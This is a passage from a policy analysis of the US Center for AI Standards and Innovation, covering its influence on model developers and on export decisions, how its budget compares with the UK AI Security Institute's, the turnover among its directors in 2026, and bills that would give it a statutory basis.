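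The center's best documented effect on a developer dates from 2025. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with NIST had led to insights about two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it had fixed. This evidence is enough to meet the highest level of the ladder.

The center seems to have mattered much less when the government itself had to make a decision. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the center was only peripherally involved. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the article attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet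 members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Two of Transformer's sources said that testing had continued as before. But nobody in government or at the companies had to take the results into account. This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and a briefing could have changed an official's mind without anyone mentioning it to a journalist. Still, the center was part of the department that formally made the export decision, so it is striking that so few accounts say its tests played a role.

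Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with these models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American center. The center may have found fewer vulnerabilities or tested later, or its results may have stayed confidential.

The table applies the ladder to the six themes into which NIST groups the seventeen tasks.

| Theme | Best evidence | Highest rung |
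|---|---|---|
| AI security research | Vulnerabilities that OpenAI fixed | Used |
| National security evaluations | Joint test of Kimi K3 | Published |
| Analysis of global competition | Assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published |
| Measurement science | Report on statistics for model tests | Published |
| Coordination between agencies | The testing taskforce | Begun |
| Voluntary standards | Practices for handling AI incidents | Published |

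Coverage is 100% for work begun, 83% for published work and 17% for work that influenced a decision. The British institute's figures for its six functions were 100%, 83% and 33%. The two bodies look almost the same on this measure, although one of them has far more money and closer links to its head of government. Coverage would probably be lower if each of the seventeen tasks had its own row instead of being grouped into six broad themes. For example, the AI hackathons that the plan called for do not appear on the listing, and as of March the work on data center security was still a list of planned steps.

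### One budget, two fractions

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money as the center. The figures differ because the two outlets count the center's money differently.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for the 2026 financial year, and the Associated Press used that figure. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal government technology. IFP explains that the loan is spread over 2025 and 2026, so about $5 million of it falls in 2026. Transformer added that $5 million to the appropriation to get $15 million.

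Both claims are consistent with a UK AISI budget equivalent to about $85 million a year, which is 8.5 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million. The $15 million figure is better for comparing spending with work done in 2026, because it is roughly what the center could spend that year, while $10 million is a better guide to what it can count on each year. The government approved the loan before the Action Plan existed and for a narrower purpose, so it may not be available for all seventeen tasks.

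IFP estimates that carrying out the tasks properly would cost $84 million a year. Developing tests and standards is the largest item, with $24.6 million for staff. A minimal version, with basic tests and little work abroad or with industry, would cost $26 million, about what the White House requested for 2027 ($27 million). IFP based its estimate partly on conversations with organizations that evaluate AI, which might benefit from a larger center. But even if the true cost were half the estimate, the request would be $15 million short.

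IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That comparison is less convincing because testing a model takes about the same number of people and computers however large the government's budget is.

A shortage of money can explain the thin coverage of the seventeen tasks, but not why assessments of Chinese models continued while reports on American ones stopped, because a full assessment of either is expensive.

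### Four months, two directors

In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him after four days, partly, according to Transformer, because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in and that officials expected to name a successor within weeks. A department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. By November 8 the center still had no permanent director.

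The center kept publishing during the vacancy, and four of its five listed outputs since the June order came out after Fall left. But an acting director who also runs all of NIST may have less time to argue the center's case at the White House, where the center's record is weakest.

The chain of command may also have changed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. An informal arrangement leaves no document to add to the remit, so a coder can only note the AP's report and its date. A coder could test the critics' fear by checking whether the center's published findings start to differ from UK AISI's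 on the same models.

### Writing the center into law

No statute protects the center, so a president could close or redirect it without a vote in Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the center a statutory basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

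The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He admitted that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Another obstacle, according to Transformer, was a House rule that kept bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

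The main argument for the bill is that it would make the center more stable. A hostile administration would find the center harder to abolish, and researchers might be more willing to join an organization they expect to survive the next election. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This is evidence that a leading developer values the center's tests, although a company might well prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

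But legal status would not solve the center's most obvious problems. Even if a law authorized funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a detailed statute, and its acting director still told staff to stop work. A law would also do little for the center's influence unless it required somebody to consider the center's results before making a decision. Functions fixed in law can also become outdated, and the center's own priorities have changed a lot since 2024. Congress could reduce that risk by writing broad functions and a few specific duties, such as publishing a summary of every completed test by a deadline. The law could still let officials leave dangerous details out of the summaries.

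Some members of Congress want larger changes. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, and lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as possible homes. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that purpose could conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise. But moving the center to a security department might make it even harder to publish, because more of the center's work could become classified.

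A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million and keep the center in the Commerce Department but outside NIST. The center would license independent organizations to audit AI models, and leading developers would need a licensed auditor. That would give the center something close to a regulator's power for the first time, although developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. The draft met opposition because it would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats thought too broad.
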